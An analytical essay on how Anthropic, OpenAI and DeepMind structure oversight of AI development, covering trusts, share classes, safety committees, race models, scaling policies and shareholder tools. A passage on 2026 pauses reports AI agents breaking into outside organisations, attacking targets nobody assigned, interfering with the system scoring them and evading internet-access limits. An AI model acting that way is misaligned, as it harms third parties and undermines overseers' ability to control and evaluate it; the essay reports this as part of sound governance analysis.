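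The company can also enforce the trust's terms against the trustees, as can groups of shareholders that have held enough of its shares for long enough. Anthropic has not described any similar remedy for the public, on whose behalf the trustees are supposed to act.

### The trustees and the directors they chose

The first trustees came mostly from charities and from groups that study AI risk. At the time, Paul Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he had founded, and Jason Matheny ran RAND, a large policy research institute. Kanika Bahl led the charity Evidence Action, and Neil Buddy Shah led the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Zach Robinson was interim head of Effective Ventures US, which housed several effective altruist projects.

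Only Shah, who chairs the trust, is left. Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined in 2025. In January 2026 the trust added Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Anthropic, 2026). Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined later that year. The fifth place was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

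The trust has lost its only alignment researcher and gained an eminent lawyer and an eminent economist. The blogger thezvi, who read the prospectus closely, concludes that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

Bernanke is better prepared than almost any AI researcher to choose directors and hold steady in a crisis. But the trustees also advise the board and management on critical decisions, particularly about the risks of AI, and four people with no technical background in AI will find it hard to tell whether a safety test was good. They can hire experts or ask the company, but the company's answer will come from the people whose work the trustees are supposed to check.

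The trust was slow at first to use its right to elect directors. It chose Jay Kreps, co-founder of the software company Confluent; Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official who had earlier been Microsoft's finance chief; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan's appointment on 14 April 2026 gave the trust's directors a majority, with four of the seven seats. The other three directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. Luke Muehlhauser, whom Tallinn had recommended in 2021, was no longer on the board.

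None of the four made a career in AI safety, which will disappoint anyone who hoped the trust would fill the board with people like Christiano. A cynic could say that any large technology company might have recruited the same four. The best defence of them comes from OpenAI's experience. The directors who dismissed Sam Altman cared about safety but, according to one of them, were inexperienced in board matters. People who have run large companies may be better at questioning a chief executive and harder to outmanoeuvre.

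Narasimhan's background in drug development is relevant to governing an AI company. According to Anthropic, he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. Drug companies routinely spend years testing a product they want to sell, and sometimes abandon it at the end. A cautious director might one day ask Anthropic to do something similar. A regulator forces drug companies to wait, but Narasimhan and his colleagues would have to impose the delay themselves.

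### What the stock market listing added

Anthropic's founders had no extra votes until 2026. Before the listing, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company planned to give them some, to protect them from outside shareholders. The registration statement Anthropic filed on 26 October sets out five classes of common stock, only one of which the public could buy.

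| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share; 49.9% of general votes between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors; no general votes | No |
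| F | A company belonging to the seven founders (Founder LLC) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The founders' 50.1% share decides the three board seats that the trust doesn't fill, along with shareholder proposals and other questions that go to a general vote. Founder LLC can't elect the trust's four directors, however large its majority in a general vote, so the founders' share and the trust's seats shouldn't be added together. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also compares the arrangement with the New York Times's, in which a family elects most of the directors through a separate class of shares.

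The Class F share keeps 50.1% of general votes even if the founders sell their other shares or the company issues more stock. At most founder-controlled companies, founders hold shares with perhaps ten votes each, so their control weakens in both cases. Based on holdings listed by Financial Express, which include some options and other rights to shares, Anthropic's seven founders own about 1.7 billion Class A shares. If they gave away 80% of those, as they have pledged, they would keep about 340 million, far fewer than Amazon holds, and still have a majority of general votes.

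The founders' control would no longer depend on their wealth. This should reassure people who worry about greed, but not those who worry about accountability, because the founders could make a very serious mistake and keep control. Corporate control this detached from ownership has a poor reputation among investors for that reason, though charities work in much the same way.

Inside Founder LLC, each founder has one vote, and a majority directs the share. Four of the seven founders can therefore decide a general vote, so the Amodei siblings need support from two of the other five. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this with SpaceX, where Elon Musk alone holds control. The contrast is fair, but the seven have worked together since before they left OpenAI in 2020, and a group that agrees on most things is a weaker check on its leader than seven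 strangers would be.

The founders could still disagree, especially if one leaves and the other six split evenly. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the votes attached to their share would then generally be split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. If 60% of the Class A votes favoured a proposal, 60% of the founders' votes would too, and it would pass. Ordinary shareholders would therefore decide the matter, at least until the founders resolved their disagreement.

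KSL reports that Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust elected both, and neither works for Anthropic. A committee like this has whatever authority the board gives it, so the other five directors could normally overrule it if they disagreed with its advice.

### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic's trust can fill three of its four board seats freely, but the fourth needs an additional approval, and without it the trust may be one director short of a majority. Under the registration statement, the trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy.

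The founders can't remove the trust's directors through their Class F share alone. But thezvi reads the registration statement as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees would use their Class E votes, which depend almost entirely on how many of their shares they have pledged to charity.

The trust's four directors have enough votes on the board to withhold a new model and dismiss Dario Amodei for resisting. But if the founders were united behind him, they could ask employees to help them overrule the trust, and the outcome would depend on what the staff thought. The outcome at OpenAI in November 2023 also depended on the staff, who threatened to leave. Anthropic's charter in effect makes part of that leverage formal.

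This arrangement has some merit. A vote is more orderly than a mass resignation, and directors who know they may have to persuade the staff will prepare a better case than OpenAI's directors did. Employees who give away their shares also have less reason than most to put profit first. But the trust would then be a much weaker check on founders who have their staff's support than on shareholders. If the people who build the models misjudge the danger, the trust works only if most of them can be persuaded to change their minds.

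Once most of the founders have left and the Class F share has ended, the Class E shares expire too. The trust would then elect a majority of directors without facing either group's special votes, and thezvi thinks it would effectively run the company. He also thinks this will happen well after the period in which Anthropic expects AI to change the world beyond recognition. If he is right, the trust will have the most power only after the decisions it was created for have been made.

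After the Class F share ends, the board will also divide into three groups of similar size, and one group will be up for election each year. On a board of seven, an outsider would have to win at least two annual elections to take four seats. The trust's seats already block such a takeover, so the staggered elections would matter most if the trust were gone too. If Anthropic's Class T stock passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. This protection is weak because the directors themselves would judge what those provisions required.

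Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap shortly after Altman's dismissal that she thought something like the crisis at OpenAI could happen at Anthropic too. She supported the effort, however, and said the founders wanted stability.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

Unlike Anthropic, which began as a company and added a body to oversee it, OpenAI began as a charity and had to decide how much control the nonprofit would keep as it became a business. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed a different restructuring on 28 October.

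The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The foundation received about 26% of the company, worth around $130 billion at the time, and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. It gave up its claim to all profits above the cap on investors' returns. Critics thought the foundation had given up something enormously valuable. Defenders replied that the caps had put off investors, and that a quarter of a company able to raise money could be worth more than all the profits above the cap in a company that couldn't.

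OpenAI's foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. It would keep those rights even if new investors halved its 26% stake.

The attorneys general also asked for terms specific to safety. The foundation's safety and security committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can demand extra precautions or stop a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair must be a director of the foundation and cannot sit on the company's board, but may attend its meetings as an observer.

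On paper, OpenAI's committee has the strongest safety power at either company because it can refuse to approve a model it thinks is dangerous. An Anthropic trustee with the same concern has to persuade directors or replace them, which could take weeks.

The weakness of OpenAI's structure is that nearly the same people oversee the company and direct it. When the restructuring took effect, everyone on the foundation's board except Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, was also a director of the company, including Altman. The foundation could therefore remove the company's directors only if its own directors voted to remove themselves or one another. The other members of the safety committee also sat on the company's board, so they might have to cancel a launch date they had approved as company directors.

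The overlap helps keep the foundation informed. Someone who attends the company's board meetings is less likely to be surprised by a release, as the old board was by ChatGPT. But Kolter gets much of this advantage by attending as an observer, without taking part in the company's decisions. Christiano's appointment in September 2026, on similar terms, reduced the overlap a little and brought in a technical expert who takes the risk of catastrophe very seriously.

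The foundation also has a financial interest that Anthropic's trustees lack. Most of its wealth is in OpenAI, so it can do less good if the company loses value, although its directors don't personally receive the profits. A committee member who blocks an important release may reduce the foundation's future grants, including any for safety work.

### The same questions for both companies

| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's foundation |
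|---|---|---|
| Who picks the overseers | The company's board chose the first trustees; trustees now choose their successors, after consulting the company | The foundation's directors choose their own successors |
| Financial interest in the company | None | About 26% of the shares in October 2025 |
| What they can stop | Nothing directly; they elect most of the directors, who can stop a release | The safety committee can halt a release |
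| Who can remove or overrule them | Other trustees, by not renewing a one-year term; founders and employees acting together | Fellow directors; the attorneys general can take a charity to court |
| Known use against management since taking its present form | None | None |

OpenAI's foundation has the stronger power, and Anthropic's trustees are more independent. A funder who could combine the two would staff a safety committee like OpenAI's with people who have no stake in the company and no seat on its board. Neither company has done that. Any management would find it hard to accept, because a few outsiders could then stop the business, nobody could overrule them, and they might be wrong.

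The last row is hard to interpret because outsiders can't tell whether an unused power is working. It may be working well, because managers don't propose what they expect the overseers to refuse, or badly, because the overseers agree with management or want to avoid a fight. Shortly after the restructuring, an Associated Press reporter asked Kolter whether his committee had ever stopped a release, and he declined to say.

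In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned release of its latest model over security concerns, CNA reports. The committee has the power to force such a decision, and its existence may have made this one easier. But CNA does not credit the committee, and managers had good reasons of their own not to release a model they couldn't secure.

The best-known use of such a power is still the dismissal of Sam Altman by an earlier board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Anyone who joins either body now knows that he was reinstated within days. That may lead them to prepare more carefully before confronting a chief executive, or to decide that it is not worth trying.

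OpenAI's arrangement has the advantage of an outside enforcer. The attorneys general negotiated its terms and would notice if OpenAI tried to abolish the safety committee. Anthropic is a business whose trust came from a private agreement. The parties known to be able to enforce that agreement are the company and its larger shareholders, who are the most likely to want less caution. Although a worried outsider has more reason to trust Anthropic's trustees to be impartial, there are more places to complain about OpenAI.

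### What is left for a worried funder to buy

These rules work as their designers intended. In November 2026 seven technology companies, including Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft, bought $26 billion of Anthropic's stock in a private sale alongside the listing. Zinner reports that all of it was Class N. Broadcom, for example, paid about $1 billion and got no vote on general matters. If one of these companies sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares will generally convert to Class A and carry votes on general matters, but those votes will still be part of the 49.9%.

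Under the charter, a philanthropist who spent $1 billion to make Anthropic more careful would have no more say over its board than one who wanted it to go faster. Tallinn's stake is worth many times more than the whole company was in 2021, yet he can't use it to elect a director against the founders' wishes. The listed company's board has no equivalent of the separate seat for later investors, because the general vote fills every seat that the trust doesn't. Elon Musk's 2025 bid for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit ran into the same obstacle.

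People worried about AI can hardly object to control rights that can't be bought, since they wanted safety to be out of reach of the highest bidder and can seldom outbid others themselves. Rights that can't be sold also can't end up with the wrong owner, as FTX's Anthropic shares did. If Open Philanthropy had received a permanent, transferable right to a seat at OpenAI in 2017, people who support it today might have been dismayed by whoever held that right in 2040.

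This prevents concerned donors from buying their way in, and the remaining routes depend on being chosen. Christiano has been both a trustee at Anthropic and a director of OpenAI's foundation, roles he reached through his research and reputation. Anthropic employees who pledge shares to charity get Class E votes, so an engineer worried about AI risk may have more formal influence over the trust's future than an equally worried billionaire. Donors can fund the research institutes and fellowships where future trustees gain their expertise, but this takes years, and the trustees may still choose someone with a different background, such as another central banker.

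Early investors in the next AI developer have a better opportunity. Anthropic's investors accepted a version of the trust in 2021, when a cautious investor's money and goodwill still mattered to the founders. A funder in a similar position could ask for an independent body instead of a board seat, because the body can outlast the funder's stake. The funder might ask to help choose the first members, since they pick everyone who comes later, and to reserve at least one place for someone who can read a safety evaluation without help. It should also ask the company to publish the exact majority that can abolish the body, though a founder who wants the trust mainly to help with recruiting will probably refuse this request while accepting the others.

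## Whether competition cancels influence

If Anthropic's directors or OpenAI's safety committee held back a dangerous model, a competitor could release a similar one a month later, after fewer tests. If this always happened, a safety-minded funder could get every decision it wanted at one company and still change little except which company caused the harm.

### A race between two companies

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this worry. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and only the winner's AI matters. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of precaution *s* from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions always slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

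A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it and 1 − *e* to each of the other teams, where *e* is enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. An enmity of 0 means that a team doesn't care who succeeds, and an enmity of 1 means that it thinks a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster.

In an example with two companies, *µ* and *e* both equal 1, and neither company knows its own capability or the other's. If both take full precautions, each has a 50% chance of succeeding safely, for an expected payoff of 0.5. If one company cuts its precautions from 1 to 0.8, its chance of winning rises to 68%. Although a win would then end in disaster one time in five, the company's expected payoff rises to 0.54. The other company's expected payoff falls to 0.32, so it has a reason to cut its precautions too.

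The two companies stop cutting precautions at 0.5, because below that the added danger outweighs the better chance of winning. Each company's payoff is now 0.25, half of what it was at the start, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Both would prefer that neither had cut precautions, but neither gains by going back to full precautions alone.

For *n* teams, precautions settle at *µ*/(*en*), capped at 1. A third company with the same enmity would therefore lower precautions to one third and raise the chance of disaster to 67%, which lends some support to Tallinn's worry that founding Anthropic was "proliferation". If the two original companies halved their enmity to 0.5, both would take full precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a promise by developers to give away part of any enormous profits. Such a promise might reduce enmity because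 losing the race would hurt less.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If the two companies in the example learn how capable they are, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a company cuts safety further when it knows that it is weak or that its competitor is close behind. In this model, an investor with contacts at several developers could do harm by telling each how far the others had got.

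The model leaves out a lot. Its companies choose once, while real developers release AI models every few months and can respond to one another. Some precautions also help a company sell its products. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports Dario Amodei's view that businesses want AI models they can easily control and understand. Competition would not cancel a director's influence over such precautions, though few customers will pay extra to reduce a small risk of human extinction.

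The size of the danger matters too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates the payoffs for two players who each commit to developing always safely or always unsafely. Two safe players earn 59 each on average. An unsafe player facing a safe one earns 121.6 unless a disaster wipes out its winnings, and the safe player earns 5.4. Two unsafe players earn 68 each if they avoid disaster.

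If the risk of disaster is between about 13% and 51%, both players would earn more if both were safe, but each still gains by being unsafe whatever the other does. Between 51% and 92%, each player does best by matching the other's choice. In that range, a director who could convince the competitor that her company would stay safe would change what both companies do. At lower risk, reassurance alone would not be enough.

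### What one director can change

In the two-company race, a director may persuade her own company to be more careful, but she can't set the competitor's precautions. The table gives the results if the competitor's precautions stay at 0.5 whatever her company does.

| Her company's precautions | Its chance of winning | Its expected payoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 50% |
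| 0.6 | 41% | 0.24 | 46% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 0.20 | 43% |
| 1 | 13% | 0.13 | 44% |

Raising precautions from 0.5 to 0.6 reduces the chance of disaster by four percentage points and lowers her company's expected payoff by only about 3%, so competition doesn't cancel her influence here. A month of extra tests may be a change of roughly this size. But raising precautions above about 0.83 makes a disaster slightly more likely, because it mostly helps the careless competitor win.

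If the competitor knows her company will take full precautions, it doesn't have to cut its own precautions as much to win. Its best level of precaution rises from 0.5 to about 0.82, and the chance of disaster falls to 12%. Her company's payoff also rises, from 0.25 to 0.33. So in this model, caution helps far more when the company promises it in advance and the competitor believes the promise.

This depends on the competitor fearing a disaster as much as her company does. A developer that thinks the danger is imaginary would have no reason to slow down. A third company would also weaken the effect, since it and the competitor would still be racing each other.

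The release of ChatGPT suggests that restraint doesn't slow competitors who can't see it. Anthropic had delayed its own chatbot, which Tallinn counted in the company's favour. But according to a review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, OpenAI released ChatGPT rather hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. If that account is right, Anthropic's delay did nothing to slow OpenAI, because OpenAI didn't know Anthropic was holding back.

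### DeepMind's search for independence

DeepMind's founders tried to settle who would control their technology years before ChatGPT. Their early investors included Tallinn, who held about 1%, and Elon Musk, who said in 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on AI. Neither could supply money and computing power on Google's scale. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of him, Musk tried to put together a competing offer to keep DeepMind away from Google. He failed, and Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The sale ended whatever shareholder rights the worried investors had.

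The founders did get Google to agree to set up an ethics board. The *Book review* describes Mustafa Suleyman, one of the founders, as the DeepMind leader most eager to press for it. The Economist's magazine 1843 reported in 2019 that a signed agreement would give such a board control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. On paper, this was a stronger right over safety than any investor in OpenAI or Anthropic is known to have obtained.

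In practice, the board did very little. Press accounts describe a single meeting, in 2015 at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Later that year Musk, one of DeepMind's most worried investors, helped to found OpenAI, which became DeepMind's most important competitor, and the race became harder for everyone to slow.

DeepMind's leaders spent years asking Google for a separate legal structure, arguing that a single corporation should not control such powerful AI. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind was in a poor position to insist. It had lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company had written off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt that year. DeepMind's founders could have resigned and started a new company, but they would have needed another backer to cover similar costs.

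DeepMind's history suggests that the need for capital can undermine safeguards before competition does. Tallinn and Musk were present at the beginning, but DeepMind's founders negotiated the ethics board, and Google's money made them dependent on the company's goodwill. Without that money, DeepMind might have stayed independent but fallen too far behind its competitors to matter.

Competition then removed much of the remaining room for caution. Mallaby concludes that "the incentives for gradualism crumbled" once consumers had embraced ChatGPT. He spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to his employer, the think tank CFR. Five months after ChatGPT's release, Hassabis told him, "This is wartime". Around the same time, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. An independent DeepMind would have had less computing power to face the same competitor, so it might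 not have stayed cautious even if it had won the talks.

### Anthropic's conditional promise

Anthropic had the advantages that DeepMind's leaders wanted, including founders who feared the technology and no corporate parent. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The central commitment, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety measures could not keep up. From October 2024 the policy also said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards.

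On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy calls this a collective action problem. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do.

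Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can already make such an argument, it will delay until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, the situation people worried about AI fear most.

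Competition was only part of the explanation. According to Anthropic (2026), tests were too ambiguous to show when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company could not achieve some of the security measures that later models might need. A developer with no competitors would have had some of these problems too.

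The replacement policy requires Anthropic to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and to publish a list of safety goals and openly grade itself on them. Readers may learn more from those reports than they could from the old pledge. Anthropic credits the earlier policy with pushing it to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, but goals it can revise will probably put less pressure on managers than a rule that could stop training.

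Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The calculations above give this argument some support, because full precautions by one company are worse than moderate ones if the competitor won't react. But the calculations also suggest that a firm promise to pause can be useful, because it might persuade competitors to race less hard. Anthropic's old pledge was weaker, since the company had already reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor was careless. It is unknown whether the pledge ever slowed anyone. Competitors may not have believed it, and there were already several of them.

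The blogger thezvi objects to the whole strategy in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that by joining the race towards superintelligence, Anthropic encourages others to race, and that the safety standards it hopes they will copy are still woefully inadequate. Anthropic answers that it can't set an example from outside the industry. Both could be right, and the strategy would then reduce risk only if better safeguards at other companies outweighed the danger of faster development.

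Safety-minded insiders did not prevent the change, and some of them defended it. One director wrote that the old approach amounted to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Under the policy, the chief executive and the company's responsible scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trust's directors did not yet have a majority that February, and any objections the trustees made are not public. Still, the change is good evidence that directors who take AI risk seriously may loosen a safety rule because of competition, without pressure from investors who are indifferent to that risk.

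### The pauses of 2026

The events of the following summer support the opposite view. In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack and tried to interfere with the system that scored them, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

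OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported that in September another agent got around limits on its internet access during training, and that OpenAI halted further training and other tool-using work on its most capable models. OpenAI also dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that month. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

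Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August it announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Training environments are simulated settings in which models learn by trial and error.

Two leading competitors slowed down some of their most valuable work within weeks of each other, though no law or agreement required it. This is evidence against the view that competition makes restraint impossible. The pauses were short, and neither company has published what they cost. But dropping a finished model probably cost OpenAI revenue, and it gave competitors time to catch up.

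Incidents were the immediate cause of each pause. OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's directors may have insisted on a pause in private, but nothing public shows that a director or an investor was responsible. The incidents also gave both companies selfish reasons to stop, since their agents had harmed other businesses and could easily do it again. A company facing lawsuits and angry customers suffers much of the harm from its own carelessness. In the race model, by contrast, nothing bad happens until the final disaster, when it is too late to pause. The companies' restraint in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of how they would respond to a danger that no company has yet seen.

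It may still show how a director can be useful. After an accident, managers have to decide quickly how long to stop and what to fix. A director who has already thought about those questions could turn a two-week pause into a two-month one. She would have had a real effect, even though she caused neither the accident nor the initial pause.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He now thought investing in safety research was not enough unless the research also had time to keep up. His two reasons, as reported in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, were that AI was starting to help build its own successors and that the Hugging Face attack showed what more capable agents might do. He believed an extra year or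 two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check whether it followed its own safety practices. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits on unchecked progress. Finally, their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, including China's. Anthropic committed only to the first step, because the others need partners. Amodei conceded that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would require government support.

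Sam Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and said that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Musk also endorsed the essay, though he thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Altman's promise is more useful than Musk's endorsement because it is specific, and because Anthropic's competitors would have less reason to act on false rumours if they trusted the evaluators' findings. But evaluators can also reveal how capable a model is, which is the information that increases the danger in the race model. Their reports would help most if they described a company's precautions in detail and revealed very little about its technical progress.

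Governments were much less receptive. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei had also asked for tighter limits on the chips that China can buy, because he thinks a slowdown that let China overtake would defeat its purpose, but asking for them makes Chinese cooperation less likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials who fear falling behind might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. It adds that a race would encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

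Staff may have had more influence than shareholders on the timing. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning shortly before the essay appeared, and Alberto thinks such events had prepared people to accept Amodei's argument. Amodei cited technical progress and the attack. He was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and sceptics called the essay marketing. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic was seeking large amounts of capital while its chief executive warned about the pace of development. A slowdown that applied to every company would also protect one that was already ahead. The essay is therefore poor evidence of willingness to accept a loss, though its argument could still be right.

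On 19 November, the day of the listing, Amodei went further and promised that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He added that the company would not give in to business or political pressure.

Amodei's promise is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's February decision that it could not promise to wait regardless of competitors. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The speech did not amend that policy or name a test that a model must pass. Because the founders control general votes, shareholders can't easily force Amodei to break his promise, and they can't force him to keep it. The first close race in which Anthropic is behind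 will show whether the promise or the February decision describes the company better.

### Changing what competitors do

If both companies in the two-company race had to take full precautions, each would have an expected payoff of 0.5 instead of 0.25. A director could therefore support a rule binding both companies on ordinary financial grounds, whereas a large delay by her company alone would cost it money. That would also make it easier to persuade colleagues who care mainly about profit. This is probably the best argument for having people who worry about AI risk inside several companies, even if none of them can stop a release.

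The argument is weaker when the companies are unequal. A developer that expects to win easily may prefer no rule, and one that is behind may suspect that the leading companies designed the rule to keep it behind. Competitors in countries without the rule could also continue as before.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a partial example of influence spreading to competitors. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its publication in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* finds that such frameworks later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. These laws apply even to competitors with nobody on their boards who is worried about AI. But they mainly require developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and don't make them all pause together.

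Recruitment can also spread a practice. Amodei says he asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He claims those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few people do this. thezvi thinks this usually does good, though he worries that candidates may exaggerate how much they care to fit in. The method works through employees' choices rather than investors' votes, and it suits practices that cost little to adopt, since a competitor is unlikely to give up six months of revenue because it lost a few engineers.

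In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation. According to thezvi, it presented five elements as a minimum and opposed a federal law that would broadly override existing state measures. Directors and investors who agree with Amodei could get their companies to support particular bills, leave trade groups that lobby against those bills, and show lawmakers which safeguards are affordable. They could also insist that the embedded evaluators report to someone outside the company. These requests cost a company much less than holding back a model, so a minority investor is more likely to win them.

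Nothing public shows that an investor or a director has persuaded a frontier developer to support a law it would otherwise have opposed. People outside the companies can campaign for the same laws without helping to fund the race. Tallinn, for example, did not need a board seat to call for a limit on computing power that would have applied to every developer. An insider's advantage is that lawmakers may take a company's own evidence more seriously, especially when it shows that a safeguard is practical.

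## What shareholders of listed AI companies can do

The public can now buy shares in most of the AI companies. Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Microsoft and Meta have been listed for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026, and Anthropic followed in November. Shareholders have legal rights that campaigners lack, and a few hundred dollars is enough to start. But most of these companies set their voting rights before they went public, in ways that limit the influence of outside shareholders.

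### The tools

The cheapest tool is a shareholder proposal, a request of up to 500 words that the company prints in its voting papers and puts to its annual meeting. Under the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, a shareholder can submit one after holding $2,000 of shares for three years, $15,000 for two or $25,000 for one. Most proposals are advisory, so the board can ignore them even if they pass. Companies may generally leave out a repeat proposal for a time if support in the last vote was under 5% on a first attempt, under 15% on a second or under 25% after that.

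Someone who first bought Anthropic shares at the listing therefore can't submit a proposal before November 2027, and shareholders realistically couldn't vote on it until a meeting in 2028.

Companies may also omit proposals about ordinary business, such as how to run a product line. For decades, a company that wanted to omit a proposal usually first asked the SEC's staff whether they would object. In February 2025, the staff made omission easier by asking whether an issue was significant to that particular company, not just to society. In November 2025, the SEC announced that its staff would stop answering most of these requests for the season ending 30 September 2026. A company only had to give notice and its reasons, and a shareholder who disagreed had to sue or complain in public.

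SEC staff still offered to say only whether a proposal was improper under state law. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had suggested that Delaware law may not entitle shareholders to make advisory proposals at all. If courts accepted that, companies incorporated in Delaware could refuse almost every proposal about AI risk. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, already lets a listed company restrict proposals to holders of $1 million of its shares or 3% of the votes.

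Small shareholders who submit proposals also risk a lawsuit. In January 2024 ExxonMobil sued Arjuna Capital, a small investment firm, over a climate proposal. Arjuna withdrew the proposal and promised not to submit another like it, and the judge then dismissed the case. Arjuna had also submitted several of the best-known proposals about AI.

Shareholders can instead vote against directors. A director with no opponent may need only a single vote to win, but many large companies expect anyone who fails to get a majority to offer to resign. A protest vote of 30% can embarrass the head of a board committee without removing anyone. Shareholders can also nominate rival candidates. Since 2022 both sides' candidates have appeared on one voting card, so shareholders can vote for a single rival without rejecting the whole board. Shareholders who nominate rivals have to pay for a campaign that reaches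 holders of at least 67% of the votes.

Large funds mostly try to influence companies through private meetings with directors and managers. In these meetings they can ask detailed questions and explain what would change their vote. A company may also concede something in private that it would fight in public. Outsiders rarely learn what was said, so it is hard for them to tell whether a meeting changed anything.

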